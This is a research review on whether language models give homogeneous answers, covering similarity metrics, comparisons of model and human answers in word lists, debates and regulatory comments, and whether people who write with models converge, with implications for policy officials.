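A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the answers would be if the models were not repeating ideas. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Only about one such pair in 2,000 reaches 0.8. But this is a weak baseline, since any two answers to the same request share a subject.

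In their September 2026 re-analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request. They identified these pairs among answers from 43 models in two ways. For 50 requests, a program grouped the answers by their embeddings. For another 15, the language model Claude Fable 5 labeled each of 100 answers per request with one main idea. The table shows their results beside the original ones, which come from a test that used a sampling method meant to increase variety.

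| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, grouped by embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |

A high score is therefore poor proof that two answers share an idea. Still, the original pairs pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and a rough calculation shows how much repetition that implies. Let $r$ be the share of all pairs above 0.8 and $b$ the share of different-idea pairs above it. Even if every pair that shares an idea scored above 0.8, the share of pairs with the same idea, $s$, would have to satisfy

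$$s \ge \frac{r-b}{1-b}$$

With $r$ at 0.61, this gives at least 43% if $b$ is 0.32 and at least 51% if $b$ is 0.20. These figures are rough because the two sets of pairs come from different samples of answers, but they suggest that much real repetition remains even under the critics' own comparison.

The critics' comparison has a weakness too, because it could understate the remaining effect. All of its answers come from models, and if models share a style when writing about a given subject, that style makes answers with different ideas more similar. Labels that are too fine would also make the effect look smaller, by treating two versions of one idea as two ideas.

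Their data are stronger evidence against using any single threshold. The typical score for answers with different ideas was 0.26 on one request and 0.90 on another. Within a request, the score was only a modest guide to whether two answers shared an idea. A pair that shared an idea scored higher than a pair that did not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The evidence that rival models blend together has a similar gap. Jiang and colleagues pooled 25 models' answers to each request, 1,250 in all, and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight different models on average. If the models never overlapped, all 50 would come from one. At the other extreme, if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 would resemble a random draw. Such a draw misses any given model with probability

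$$\binom{1200}{50}\Big/\binom{1250}{50}\approx 0.125$$

so it would include about $25 \times 0.875 \approx 22$ models. Eight is well short of that, and nobody knows what 25 independent human writers would score.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026. They kept the main figures but now describe the comparison with unrelated requests as unmatched and acknowledge that embedding similarity may miss some of the variation in creative answers. In the first version, they concluded that the remedy must come from changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this, partly because rewording the requests raised the measured variety, and the revision is more cautious on this.

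### One river and many rarities

The original paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor involving time. The paper's first version reported that the models' answers formed just two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. The revision reports only that two regions stand out in a plot.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this without embeddings, by having a language model record what each answer compared time to. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. They then collected 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A river appeared in 80.5% of these, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other images appeared less often.

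So the two-cluster description was wrong, but the correction provides little evidence of variety, since the answers have one dominant image instead of two. The newer models also look more varied than they are, because 132 of the 750 answers offered several metaphors to choose from, which makes the percentages add up to more than 100. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river and no other image exceeded 5.2%.

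Time is an extreme case, however. The critics also asked for metaphors on 11 other subjects and had a model label the main idea in a sample of the answers. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature. A paper that used nature as its example would have made the answers look much more varied.

Counting the ideas in a set of answers can show differences that are lost in an average similarity score. Suppose a council collects 50 answers on how to reduce rough sleeping. Forty recommend supported housing in nearly the same words, with a similarity of 0.86 to one another. The other ten each recommend something different, with a similarity of 0.70 to every other answer. The average across all pairs is 0.80. If all 50 answers instead recommended supported housing in looser wording, the average could also be 0.80,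 even though the set would contain one option rather than eleven.

A simple count has the opposite fault, because it gives an option that appears once the same weight as one that appears forty times. Researchers therefore often use an effective number, based on each option's share of the answers, $p_i$:

$$N=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

If all options are equally common, $N$ is the number of options. The council's first set has an effective number of 2.6, and the second has 1. The twelve metaphor subjects averaged 3.3 ideas each, excluding ideas too rare to count reliably.

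### The same word from a hundred models

In Parikh's census, two answers match only if they are the same word, so comparing them requires neither embeddings nor a judge. Each of the 105 models answered each of the 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times. For 28 of the requests, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Answers from the 87 models from major developers were at least as concentrated as those from the full set, so small or unusual models do not explain the pattern.

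Parikh also scored each model by how surprising its answers were, given the other models' answers. An answer that makes up half of the other models' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores 3 bits. The heavily post-trained assistants from the major developers scored lowest, with Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest of all. The models that scored highest had little post-training or were tuned to play characters.

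Some of that originality was due to chance. WizardLM-2, one of the models tuned for character, scored about 3 bits at a temperature of 1. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, so that the model always gave its most likely answer, its score fell to 0.94 bits, making it the most conventional model of all. Its most likely answers were the same as other models', but at a temperature of 1 it gave them less often than the others did. Step-by-step reasoning, which many current products use by default, also pushed models towards common answers. Of 25 models on which Parikh could switch it off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

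Models that avoided the favourite answer also tended to agree on the alternative. When a model named an inventor other than Edison, it named Tesla 95% of the time, and when it named a condiment other than ketchup, it named mustard 91% of the time. If the same pattern holds for policy options, an official who rejects one model's first suggestion and asks a rival model for something else might get the same second suggestion as every other office.

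### What people write when asked the same thing

None of this shows that models are narrower than people. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a hundred people asked for a metaphor for time might mostly do the same. Jiang and colleagues had people rate answers but not write them, so their study leaves open how varied people's own answers would have been. Twenty-five people judged each answer, and they often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models' scores matched the average human ratings less well when people rated answers about equally. This matters for preference tuning because a reward model that scores one of two equally good answers higher will push the chat model towards that answer.

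Collecting human answers has become difficult. In a small trial, Schaeffer and colleagues gave three requests to paid online workers. They suspected that language models had written most of the replies, so they did not use them.

Parikh avoided this problem by using data from before chatbots. Around 2004, psychologists asked American undergraduates to list members of categories such as trees and fruits, and Parikh took the first item on each list. In 18 of the 20 categories that both studies covered, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students'. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' trees and 31% of the students'. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of students, but the models gave it in only 3 of 828 answers.

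The two exceptions, occupations and countries, show how much the comparison depends on who answers. The figures for occupations were almost level. For countries, two thirds of the students named the United States, presumably because they lived there. The tasks also differed, since the students wrote long lists and the models gave one word. Wording can matter a great deal too. Diamond made up 30% of answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when the prompt said "a precious stone" instead.

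A person gives one first answer, whereas each model gave eight, so Parikh also counted one vote per model in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students, and 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one student had also given. On this evidence, models draw on the same answers as people but use far fewer of them.

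*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison on longer texts. The study used a public collection of requests in 13 languages, each with about three answers by different people, and put the same requests to 23 models. Similarity averaged 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

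The fair comparison is between different models and different people, because no single person answered the same request 50 times. The gap in that comparison is 0.093, less than half the gap with a single model. People who answer the same request are fairly similar by this measure, as the critics would expect, but models are more similar still.

Davey and colleagues found the single-model gap in every language. They also found it with two other embedding models and with a measure based only on shared words. The gap was smallest in Basque, where it could have been due to chance under one of the embedding models. Models that translated better into a language also tended to write less varied text in it, so improving a model's skill in a language may not be enough to fix the problem.

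The models wrote much longer answers than the people did, and longer texts may score as more alike because they make more of the same points. Cutting every text to 500 characters left the single-model gap unchanged, but this compared mostly complete human answers with only the openings of the models' answers. The study also covered only models with downloadable weights, so it excluded the commercial assistants that many officials use.

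### From rivers and oaks to policy options

Given this dispute, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the word "hivemind" suggests. Models give one answer far more often than the others, different models often have the same most common answer, and in simple categories they do so more than people. Nearly every test still found rare answers alongside the common one.

Metaphors and single words are a poor guide to what this means for an official. Nothing is at stake in naming a tree, and an oak is no better an answer than a larch. A model that keeps recommending supported housing might be repeating a habit, or it might be responding to the evidence, and a measure of repetition can't tell which. The requests in Jiang and colleagues' collection are also far from government work. About 58% asked for creative writing and 15% for ideas, while only 2% asked for help with a decision. (One request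 could belong to several categories.)

Officials also usually ask for a list, which may produce answers that a request for one item would miss. Of the 37 images of time in the critics' newer answers, 26 appeared only when a model offered several metaphors. A model whose first suggestion is supported housing nine times out of ten could still include Housing First in a list of six. But if different models also share their lower-ranked suggestions, they could all give the same six.

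Policy options are hard to count because the boundaries between them are unclear. Housing First for people leaving prison could count as a separate option or as a version of Housing First, and the choice changes the result. Two studies, Peter and colleagues' on climate solutions and *Argument Collapse* on newspaper debates, are closer to policy work than studies of metaphors or single words because they compare proposals and arguments.

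For policy options, the human baseline would be longlists that officials wrote without a model. Departments presumably still hold some from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers could use them as Parikh used the undergraduates' lists, provided they gave the model only the evidence officials had at the time.

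## Which policy arguments models leave out

There are no human longlists to compare with a model's policy options, so the nearest substitutes are arguments people have made in public about policy questions. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim and colleagues compared models' essays with essays from newspaper and magazine debates. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) compared models' comments on proposed US regulations with the comments people sent. In both studies, the models missed many of the specific arguments people made but also raised some that people had not.

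### One argument from five models

Kim and colleagues collected 1,039 essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature that ended in 2018, and 448 longer replies from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. They put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. Each model wrote several essays on each question, and the researchers took one representative main argument per model.

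A smaller Gemini model extracted the main argument of each essay and judged how far each pair of arguments in a debate overlapped. The unique rate is the share of a group's arguments that have no substantial overlap with any other in a sample from the same group. If a group $G$ has $|G|$ arguments, argument $i$ overlaps with $d_i$ of the others, and each sample contains $m$ arguments, the rate is

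$$U_m(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\binom{|G|-1-d_i}{m-1}\Big/\binom{|G|-1}{m-1}$$

No sample contained more than five arguments. Without that limit, a debate with nine human writers would have offered more chances of a match than five models do.

In the cleanliness debate, all five models made the same case for moderate hygiene, so their unique rate was zero. Two of the nine human writers agreed with the models. If those two matched each other and the other seven matched nobody, a sample of five that included one of the two would have a $\binom{7}{4}/\binom{8}{4}$, or one-half, chance of leaving out the other. The human unique rate would then be $(7+2\times\tfrac12)/9$, or 89%.

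Across the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums. In the newspaper debates, 77% of the models' arguments overlapped with something a human writer had said.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the models. Editors invited the essayists, and an editor planning a debate has good reason to pick people who disagree. Nine officials from one housing department would probably repeat one another more. Choosing a representative argument for each model also removes the variation among its essays, while the quirks of each person's single essay remain. These choices probably widen the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain a difference between two thirds and one in thirty.

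The labelling looks reliable on whether two arguments overlap substantially, which is the distinction that matters here. Two of the researchers each judged this for 100 pairs of arguments, and the Gemini judge agreed with each of them on 93. The models also don't seem to have been repeating debates from their training data, since the pattern held in six *Boston Review* forums from 2025 and 2026, some of them too recent for at least three of the models to have trained on. In those six forums, 84.0% of human arguments and 35.6% of models' arguments were unique.

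### What a request for variety brings back

Kim and colleagues then asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible in stance, central claim and reasons. In the cleanliness debate, essays from four of the five models now included the case for better hand-washing, and essays from four traced the obsession to advertisers and nineteenth-century social change. Only one model's essays included the argument that standards of cleanliness differ between cultures, and only one model's included the argument about religious ritual. The essays also included arguments that none of the nine people had made, such as that Americans are careful about hygiene in private but careless in public.

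The request worked far better on some models than on others. The share of unique arguments within a model's own set was 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini, whose arguments were more varied than the human writers'. Yet Gemini's essays covered only 55% of the distinct human arguments, so a model can produce varied arguments and still miss nearly half of those people made. Claude's essays covered the least, at 50%.

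People also miss many of each other's arguments. A unique rate of 65.3% means that up to four fellow writers together matched only about 35% of a given writer's arguments. One model did better with about five varied essays, missing about half. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the model's figure counts an argument once however many people made it, and the editors' choice of writers probably lowers the human figure. Even so, an official who explicitly asks a model for a range of arguments may get a better forecast of the next critic's arguments than a few colleagues could give. The severe narrowing appeared when each model answered without being asked for variety, which is how most people use one.

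Pooling all five models' varied essays raised coverage to 73.9%. They recovered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. Some of the missing arguments were perfectly ordinary policy options. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, one of the four human writers proposed higher entrance fees. No model made that its main argument, though all five argued for restricted access and reservations, which no human writer had done. In a debate about rebuilding coastal homes, one of five people wanted to cut subsidies and change land-use rules to limit building in risky places, and again no model did. (A model could still have mentioned either idea in passing, since this test covers only an essay's main argument.)

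### The same reasons in general terms

Two people can support the same policy for different reasons, and a minister may need to hear both. Kim and colleagues compared the supporting points made in 16 debates in which at least three people and all five models had made the same main argument. Of the people's supporting points, 41.0% were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. Asking the models for variety raised their figure to 22.9%.

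These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a match. When the researchers counted only equivalent points as matches, not those that overlapped strongly, 94.9% of human points and 60.6% of the models' points were unique. People were still more varied, but most of the models' points were now unique too. Sixteen debates is also a small sample, and the researchers selected them because people and models already agreed on the conclusion.

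The team had a language model describe how the two sets of points differed, without telling it which set was which. People tended to cite a particular case or propose a concrete measure, while models tended to give general principles and qualified statements. For example, when the question was whether government should require better cybersecurity, a human writer said that companies could prevent breaches with complex passwords and frequent software patches. MiniMax wrote that security failures create "significant externalities". Both points support regulation, but only the human writer named measures it might require.

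Models given a person's viewpoint did not come up with that person's reasons. The researchers gave each model a human writer's background, tone and main argument and asked it to write that person's essay. When all five models wrote as the same person, 6.8% of their supporting points were unique. When one model wrote as several different people, an average of 18.4% were unique, still less than half the human rate.

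### Comments on proposed US rules

Debate essays are written for newspaper readers. Comments on a proposed regulation are closer to policy work because they respond to a draft and can change it. One commenter told the Federal Aviation Administration that a proposed restricted airspace would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, and the final rule limited use of the airspace to 36 days.

Spangher and colleagues built a test from 558 US rulemakings and 43,371 distinct claims from public comments. They showed each model the provisions of a proposed rule and asked it to predict the public's comments. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, all of which newer models have since outperformed.

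Depending on the model, between 18% and 30% of the claims matched one made by a real commenter. More than half of the rest addressed a topic that commenters had raised but made a point that none of them had made. The study does not report how often one commenter's claims match those of others, so there is no human baseline for comparison. It also does not establish whether the unmatched points were any good, and an agency might value a sound objection that no member of the public had thought of.

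The kinds of claims differed more clearly. The table compares real commenters with GPT-5 mini, the only model for which the study gives these figures.

| Share of claims | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a change to the rule | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose it outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Support it outright | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argue from procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from technical points | 16.9% | 22.1% |
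| Argue from law | 12.4% | 16.2% |
| Argue from costs and benefits | 5.1% | 13.6% |
| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A typical procedural claim is that a provision is unclear or lacks detail about how it will work. Suppose a ministry proposed that councils must offer everyone sleeping rough a bed within a week. On these figures, a model would mostly generate requests to define "offer" and extend the deadline. It would rarely generate the argument that a dormitory bed does not solve homelessness, and almost never an account of the last hostel turning someone away because of a dog.

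The prompt may account for part of this, because its instructions to be specific and to refer to requirements, thresholds or actors in the provisions invite proposals for amendment. A language model assigned the labels for direction and type of argument, and nobody had yet checked them when the paper came out. One researcher had checked about ten labels from each of eleven other steps and found nearly all of them right. The differences are so large that moderate labelling errors would probably not reverse them. Chatbots may also have written some of the recent "human" comments, which would make people and models look more alike than they are. The study did not try to detect such comments.

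The models commented on 78% to 99% of a rule's provisions, while all the human commenters together commented on 46%. People focus on a few contentious provisions and ignore the rest, so a model could help an official who wants every provision checked. The prompt also encouraged wide coverage, because it required the model to attach each claim to a numbered provision. But a model can cover most of a rule and still make a narrow range of arguments, if its complaint about each provision is that it needs more detail.

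Commenting also differs from drafting. A commenter responds to a rule someone has already written, whereas an official drawing up a longlist has to think of the measures. A model that seldom opposes a proposal might still suggest a good alternative when asked. This study is therefore most relevant to the final step of drafting, when officials test a text on other people and a few may use a model as a stand-in for the public.

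### Interest groups and personas

Spangher and colleagues also compared the models' positions with those of real commenters. When a model and a commenter made a point about the same thing, a judge recorded whether the two points agreed or disagreed. The table shows how often they agreed, by the interest the commenter represented.

| | Government | Industry | Labour unions | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
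| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 59% | 38% | 57% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 60% | 48% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 68% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 44% | 26% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 55% | 46% | 53% |
| Other human commenters | Too few cases | 77% | Too few cases | 75% |

The paper's summary describes this as a fundamental skew, but its appendix is more cautious, and rightly so. Other people also disagree with unions. Union claims agreed with human claims about other rules from the same agency 14% of the time, compared with 23% to 36% for other groups. This suggests the models roughly took the side of the typical commenter, who does not make the unions' demands about safety. The judge's verdicts of disagreement were also unreliable, since four other judge models confirmed only 18% to 33% of them on a sample. However, unions still had the lowest agreement when two other models judged all the pairs.

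The models missed most of what every group said, but a separate calculation suggests that they did not overlook unions in particular. Each group's share of the human claims that the models reproduced was within a few per cent of what random selection within each rulemaking would give. The larger omission in this study was therefore certain kinds of argument, above all those based on values and experience, which any group might use.

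Personas did little to make the models' claims more like those of real commenters. Spangher and colleagues had each model write as seven kinds of commenter, including a company, a union, a law firm and an ordinary citizen, and pooled the results. With personas, GPT-5 reproduced 60.4% of the human claims, up from 37.8%, but it wrote three times as many claims. The share of its claims that a real person had also made rose only from 18.1% to 20.3%. A model writing as a union was only slightly more likely to reproduce unions' claims than those of other commenters.

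What the persona did change was the model's stance. GPT-5 agreed with unions' claims 76% of the time when it wrote as a government body and 51% when it wrote as an individual. An official who asked for "the union view" would get a different position supported by much the same material. Supplying facts drawn from other public comments helped GPT-5 more, raising the share of matching claims to 24.7%. This suggests that the model lacked knowledge of what these groups had seen and measured, which an instruction to speak for them cannot provide. The personas were only a paragraph long, so richer ones might do better. (Other remedies are a separate question.)

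### What "consensus-flavoured" means in measurements

The models' writing could be called consensus-flavoured, and these studies allow a fairly exact definition of the term. A consensus-flavoured text makes the same main argument as other models' texts, asks for amendments where people would express support or opposition, and gives reasons that concern process or general principles more than values, experience or a particular case. It also takes sides less firmly. In the newspaper debates with two clear sides, asking the models for variety led them to back each side about as often as people did, but raised the share of essays with a strong stance only from 63.4% to 66.4%, compared with 76.1% for people.

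The difference in firmness is the weakest part of this definition. One researcher checked the stance labels on 20 essays and agreed with 70% of them. The models' essays seem to put the case more mildly than the human ones, but most still took a strong stance. Only 9.4% were neutral or noncommittal, compared with 7.2% of the human essays.

The word "consensus" could also mislead because the agreement is mainly among models. On cleanliness, most people argued for something other than the models' shared position. In the rulemaking study, models agreed with real commenters less often than the commenters agreed with one another. GPT-5 mini supported the government's proposals outright even less often than people did, so it was not simply favouring them.

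On Silicon Valley's influence on the US government, all five models in Kim and colleagues' study argued that technology experts help modernise public services but threaten democratic accountability. When asked for variety, none argued, as human writers had, that the industry's lack of demographic diversity leaves it with blind spots, or that its lobbying for more skilled-worker visas deserves scepticism. Instead, all five added that the arrival of technology experts was a necessary corrective for government, which no human writer had argued.

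Models also gave the same reasons for opposite conclusions more often than people did. Kim and colleagues compared strongly worded essays on opposing sides of 26 debates. On average, 12.7% of the supporting points in a pair of model-written essays appeared on both sides, compared with 6.5% for pairs written by people. For example, two model-written essays took opposite positions on applying Western child labour standards in developing countries, but both included the point that bans can push children into more dangerous informal work. An official who asked a model for the case for and against a policy would get opposite conclusions, but fewer distinct considerations than there appear to be.

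### What automatic evaluators reward

Neither study compared a model before and after preference tuning, so neither can show that tuning caused any of this. Kim and colleagues did test whether the tools developers use to score answers favour common arguments. They used six evaluators to score essays from 102 debates in which some essays made an argument that others shared and some made a unique one. Three evaluators were reward models trained on preference data, one of them for creative writing, and the other three used a language model as a judge.

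All six evaluators favoured the common arguments. Among human essays, the common argument won in 59% to 75% of debates, depending on the evaluator, and among the models' essays in 62% to 72%. Only one of the twelve results, the creative-writing model's preference among human essays, could easily be due to chance. If a company's own reward model also favours common arguments, preference tuning would push its chat model towards them, much as the theory of typicality bias predicts.

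Common arguments may be common because they are good. The evaluator that rated argument quality on 15 criteria also scored the common argument higher in 62% to 64% of debates. The five companies also may not use reward models like these, two of which are public models with about 8 billion parameters. The result shows that a plausible incentive exists, but not how strongly it affected GPT-5.5 or Claude.

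The evaluators had a stronger preference for models' writing. When a person and a model made the same main argument, the two general reward models preferred the model's essay in every debate that was not a tie, and the three language-model judges did so in 89% to 96%. Only the creative-writing model had no clear preference. An organisation that used such tools to screen consultation responses or rank draft options could therefore mark down human contributions, including those with arguments its own model had missed.

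### Ten Chinese policy papers

Human experts can prefer a model's proposals too. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the policy recommendations from ten papers in a leading Chinese journal on social security, then asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to write new ones based on the rest of each paper. Three experts ranked the models' proposals and the original authors' without knowing the source of each. DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine of the ten topics, and GPT-4o came last on nine.

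One paper on social insurance for delivery riders and couriers called for stricter identification of employment relationships, better supervision and a tiered system of insurance. DeepSeek-R1 addressed similar issues but gave numbers. For example, it proposed calculating pension contributions on 40% to 50% of the standard base for workers earning less than 60% of the local average wage. It also suggested self-service insurance terminals at delivery depots, which the paper had not mentioned, but left out the paper's proposals on minimum contribution periods for pensions and on outpatient insurance. An official with both lists would have had more options than with either alone.

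DeepSeek-R1's results are the best evidence in these three studies that a model can add policy options. GPT-4o offered mostly bland generalities. On care for disabled elderly people, it recommended promoting respect for parents and raising public awareness, while the human author proposed paid care leave and treating the whole family as the unit of policy. The experts found DeepSeek-R1's plans more innovative than the researchers' but also more expensive, riskier and harder to carry out. In the couriers case, DeepSeek-R1 had assessed costs as controllable and predicted low resistance.

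The comparison may have favoured DeepSeek-R1. Ke and colleagues used that same model to condense the researchers' paragraphs into bullet points, to hide which texts people had written. Other people checked that the bullet points kept the meaning, but condensing usually removes detail, and detail was one thing the experts praised in DeepSeek-R1's answers. The sample was also small, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and one of the three authors works for Baichuan, a Chinese AI company.

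The experts ranked the quality of one answer from each source, so the study provides little evidence about the range of ideas. A provincial office wanting one detailed plan for couriers might reasonably have chosen DeepSeek-R1's. Nobody checked whether a second province asking the same question would have received a different plan.

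## Whether people who write with models converge

A model that keeps suggesting supported housing narrows policy only if officials take up the suggestion. In most experiments that compare texts written with and without a model, the assisted texts are more alike, though usually by a modest amount. In one large experiment, they were less alike. Other studies concern people's opinions, which can shift towards a model's view without becoming more alike.

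### A base model, a tuned model and no model

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 freelance writers to write short essays on topics from a *New York Times* series for students, such as the most important things people learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human feedback. With either model, the writer could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or reject them. The experiment produced 300 essays, ten per topic in each condition.

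Writers relied on the two models about equally. They accepted a suggestion roughly 70% of the time they asked for one, and the model's share of the text was 36% with GPT-3 and 32% with InstructGPT. Another language model summarised each essay as a list of about seven key points, so that the researchers could compare content as well as wording.

| | No model | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
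| Overlap between essays' key points on the same topic | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Overlap among the five suggestions offered | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than the unaided ones. The figures in the second row depend on how similar two points must be to count as one, but the InstructGPT essays were the least varied at every cut-off the researchers tried. At the cut-off in the table, a hundred InstructGPT essays contained about 37 fewer distinct points than a hundred unaided essays, out of nearly 700. Some of the similarity may come from essays repeating the question, since the scores are based on shared wording and several of the most repeated phrases, such as "selfish to pursue risky sports", echoed the essay topics.

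The software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' text from the models'. The phrases that people wrote themselves were as varied with a model as without one. Their own key points were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3, whereas the points InstructGPT supplied were more alike than GPT-3's. So the tuned model doesn't seem to have changed how people thought during a 15-minute task. But the assisted essays were about as long as the unaided ones, so the third of the text that the model wrote replaced text people would otherwise have written themselves. An official who drafts policy with a model could likewise contribute fewer ideas, even if those ideas are as varied as before.

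Padmakumar and He's experiment bears more directly on preference tuning than any other experiment with writers, because it changed the model while keeping the writers, topics and software the same. Most others compare a tuned model with no model at all, so they cannot show whether an untuned model would have had the same effect. However, InstructGPT had gone through both SFT and reinforcement learning, and GPT-3 had gone through neither, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two stages. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, call InstructGPT "instruction-tuned", while Padmakumar and He call it "feedback-tuned", and both labels are fair. The version in the experiment also belonged to OpenAI's later GPT-3.5 series, so its pretraining probably differed as well. SFT could account for much of the result,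 given how much variety it removes in open models. A group of writers using an SFT-only version of the same model would have helped to show how much was due to each stage.

### Better stories, more alike

Later experiments used chat models that had completed every stage of training. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help.

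When writers could use up to five ideas from a model, their stories scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which roughly meant how publishable they were. The least creative writers, according to a word-association test, gained the most. But the assisted stories were also more similar to one another in meaning. Similarity rose by 10.7% of the range among unaided stories when writers could have one idea, and by 8.9% when they could have five, so offering more ideas did little to restore variety. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from the help but readers get a narrower set of stories.

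People may not be able to notice their ideas converging with those of others. Anderson and colleagues had participants think of ways to improve a toy, or consequences of an impossible event such as gravity becoming very weak. Participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, for half the tasks and a deck of cards with cryptic hints such as "Turn it upside down" for the other half. The 33 people in the analysis came up with about 15% more ideas with ChatGPT, covering 27% more categories. Each person's list was as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards, but ideas from different people were closer together, with an average distance from the group's centre of 0.24 with ChatGPT and 0.28 with the cards. An official using ChatGPT this way would see a longer and broader list than usual, and would have no reason to suspect that colleagues elsewhere had much the same one.

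That difference was barely statistically significant. When the researchers counted by hand the ideas that nobody else had thought of, they found no reliable difference between ChatGPT and the cards. The cards may also have pushed people towards unusual ideas, so the study doesn't show how ChatGPT users compare with people working without help.

Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave, Christian Terwiesch and others re-analysed earlier brainstorming experiments and found that ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons with people who used other methods, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 6% of the ChatGPT users' ideas were unique, compared with all of the ideas from people who didn't use it. Several participants independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The toy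 is an extreme case, and one of the experiments showed no clear loss of diversity, perhaps because the task left little room for variation. Participants had also often given ChatGPT similar prompts. In Anderson and colleagues' study too, 31 of the 36 participants simply pasted in the task.

People's writing seems to converge more when they hand more of the work to a model. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) cites an experiment by Chen and Chan in which the similarity of people's advertisements rose by 60% when they used a model as a ghostwriter and by 32% when they used it to review what they had written. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most research has studied models as assistants to a human author. Few experiments have tested what a person adds when a model does most of the writing.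 An official who asks a model for a complete first draft is closer to the latter case, so existing studies may understate how much policy drafts converge.

### The pooled evidence

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity with AI use. The result held up when they varied the analysis, and selective publication did not explain it. An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), also found that collaboration with AI reduced the diversity of ideas.

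*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the 19 studies, puts the effect at a third of a standard deviation ($d = 0.334$). If scores follow a bell curve and we pick one assisted and one unassisted text at random, the assisted text would resemble its neighbours more than the unassisted text resembles its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The effect is far smaller than the gap between models and people in the newspaper debates.

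An average over stories, toys and pictures is a poor estimate for policy, however, and the variation between tasks is less reassuring. De Rooij and Biskjaer found stronger effects when people had to generate ideas within constraints than when almost any answer would do. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives improving public transport as an example of the first kind of task and listing uses for a paperclip as an example of the second. Options for reducing rough sleeping plainly belong with public transport. (The programming students who used Copilot also converged more on problems that called for a particular kind of solution.)

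In a few of the studies, participants' work still tended to be more alike when they went on to new tasks without AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer say only that the effect "may persist", and they told Dolan that the evidence was preliminary. That evidence is in some tension with Padmakumar and He's finding that the text people wrote themselves was unaffected. But Padmakumar and He looked only at text written while the model was available, and they warned that repeated use might have different effects.

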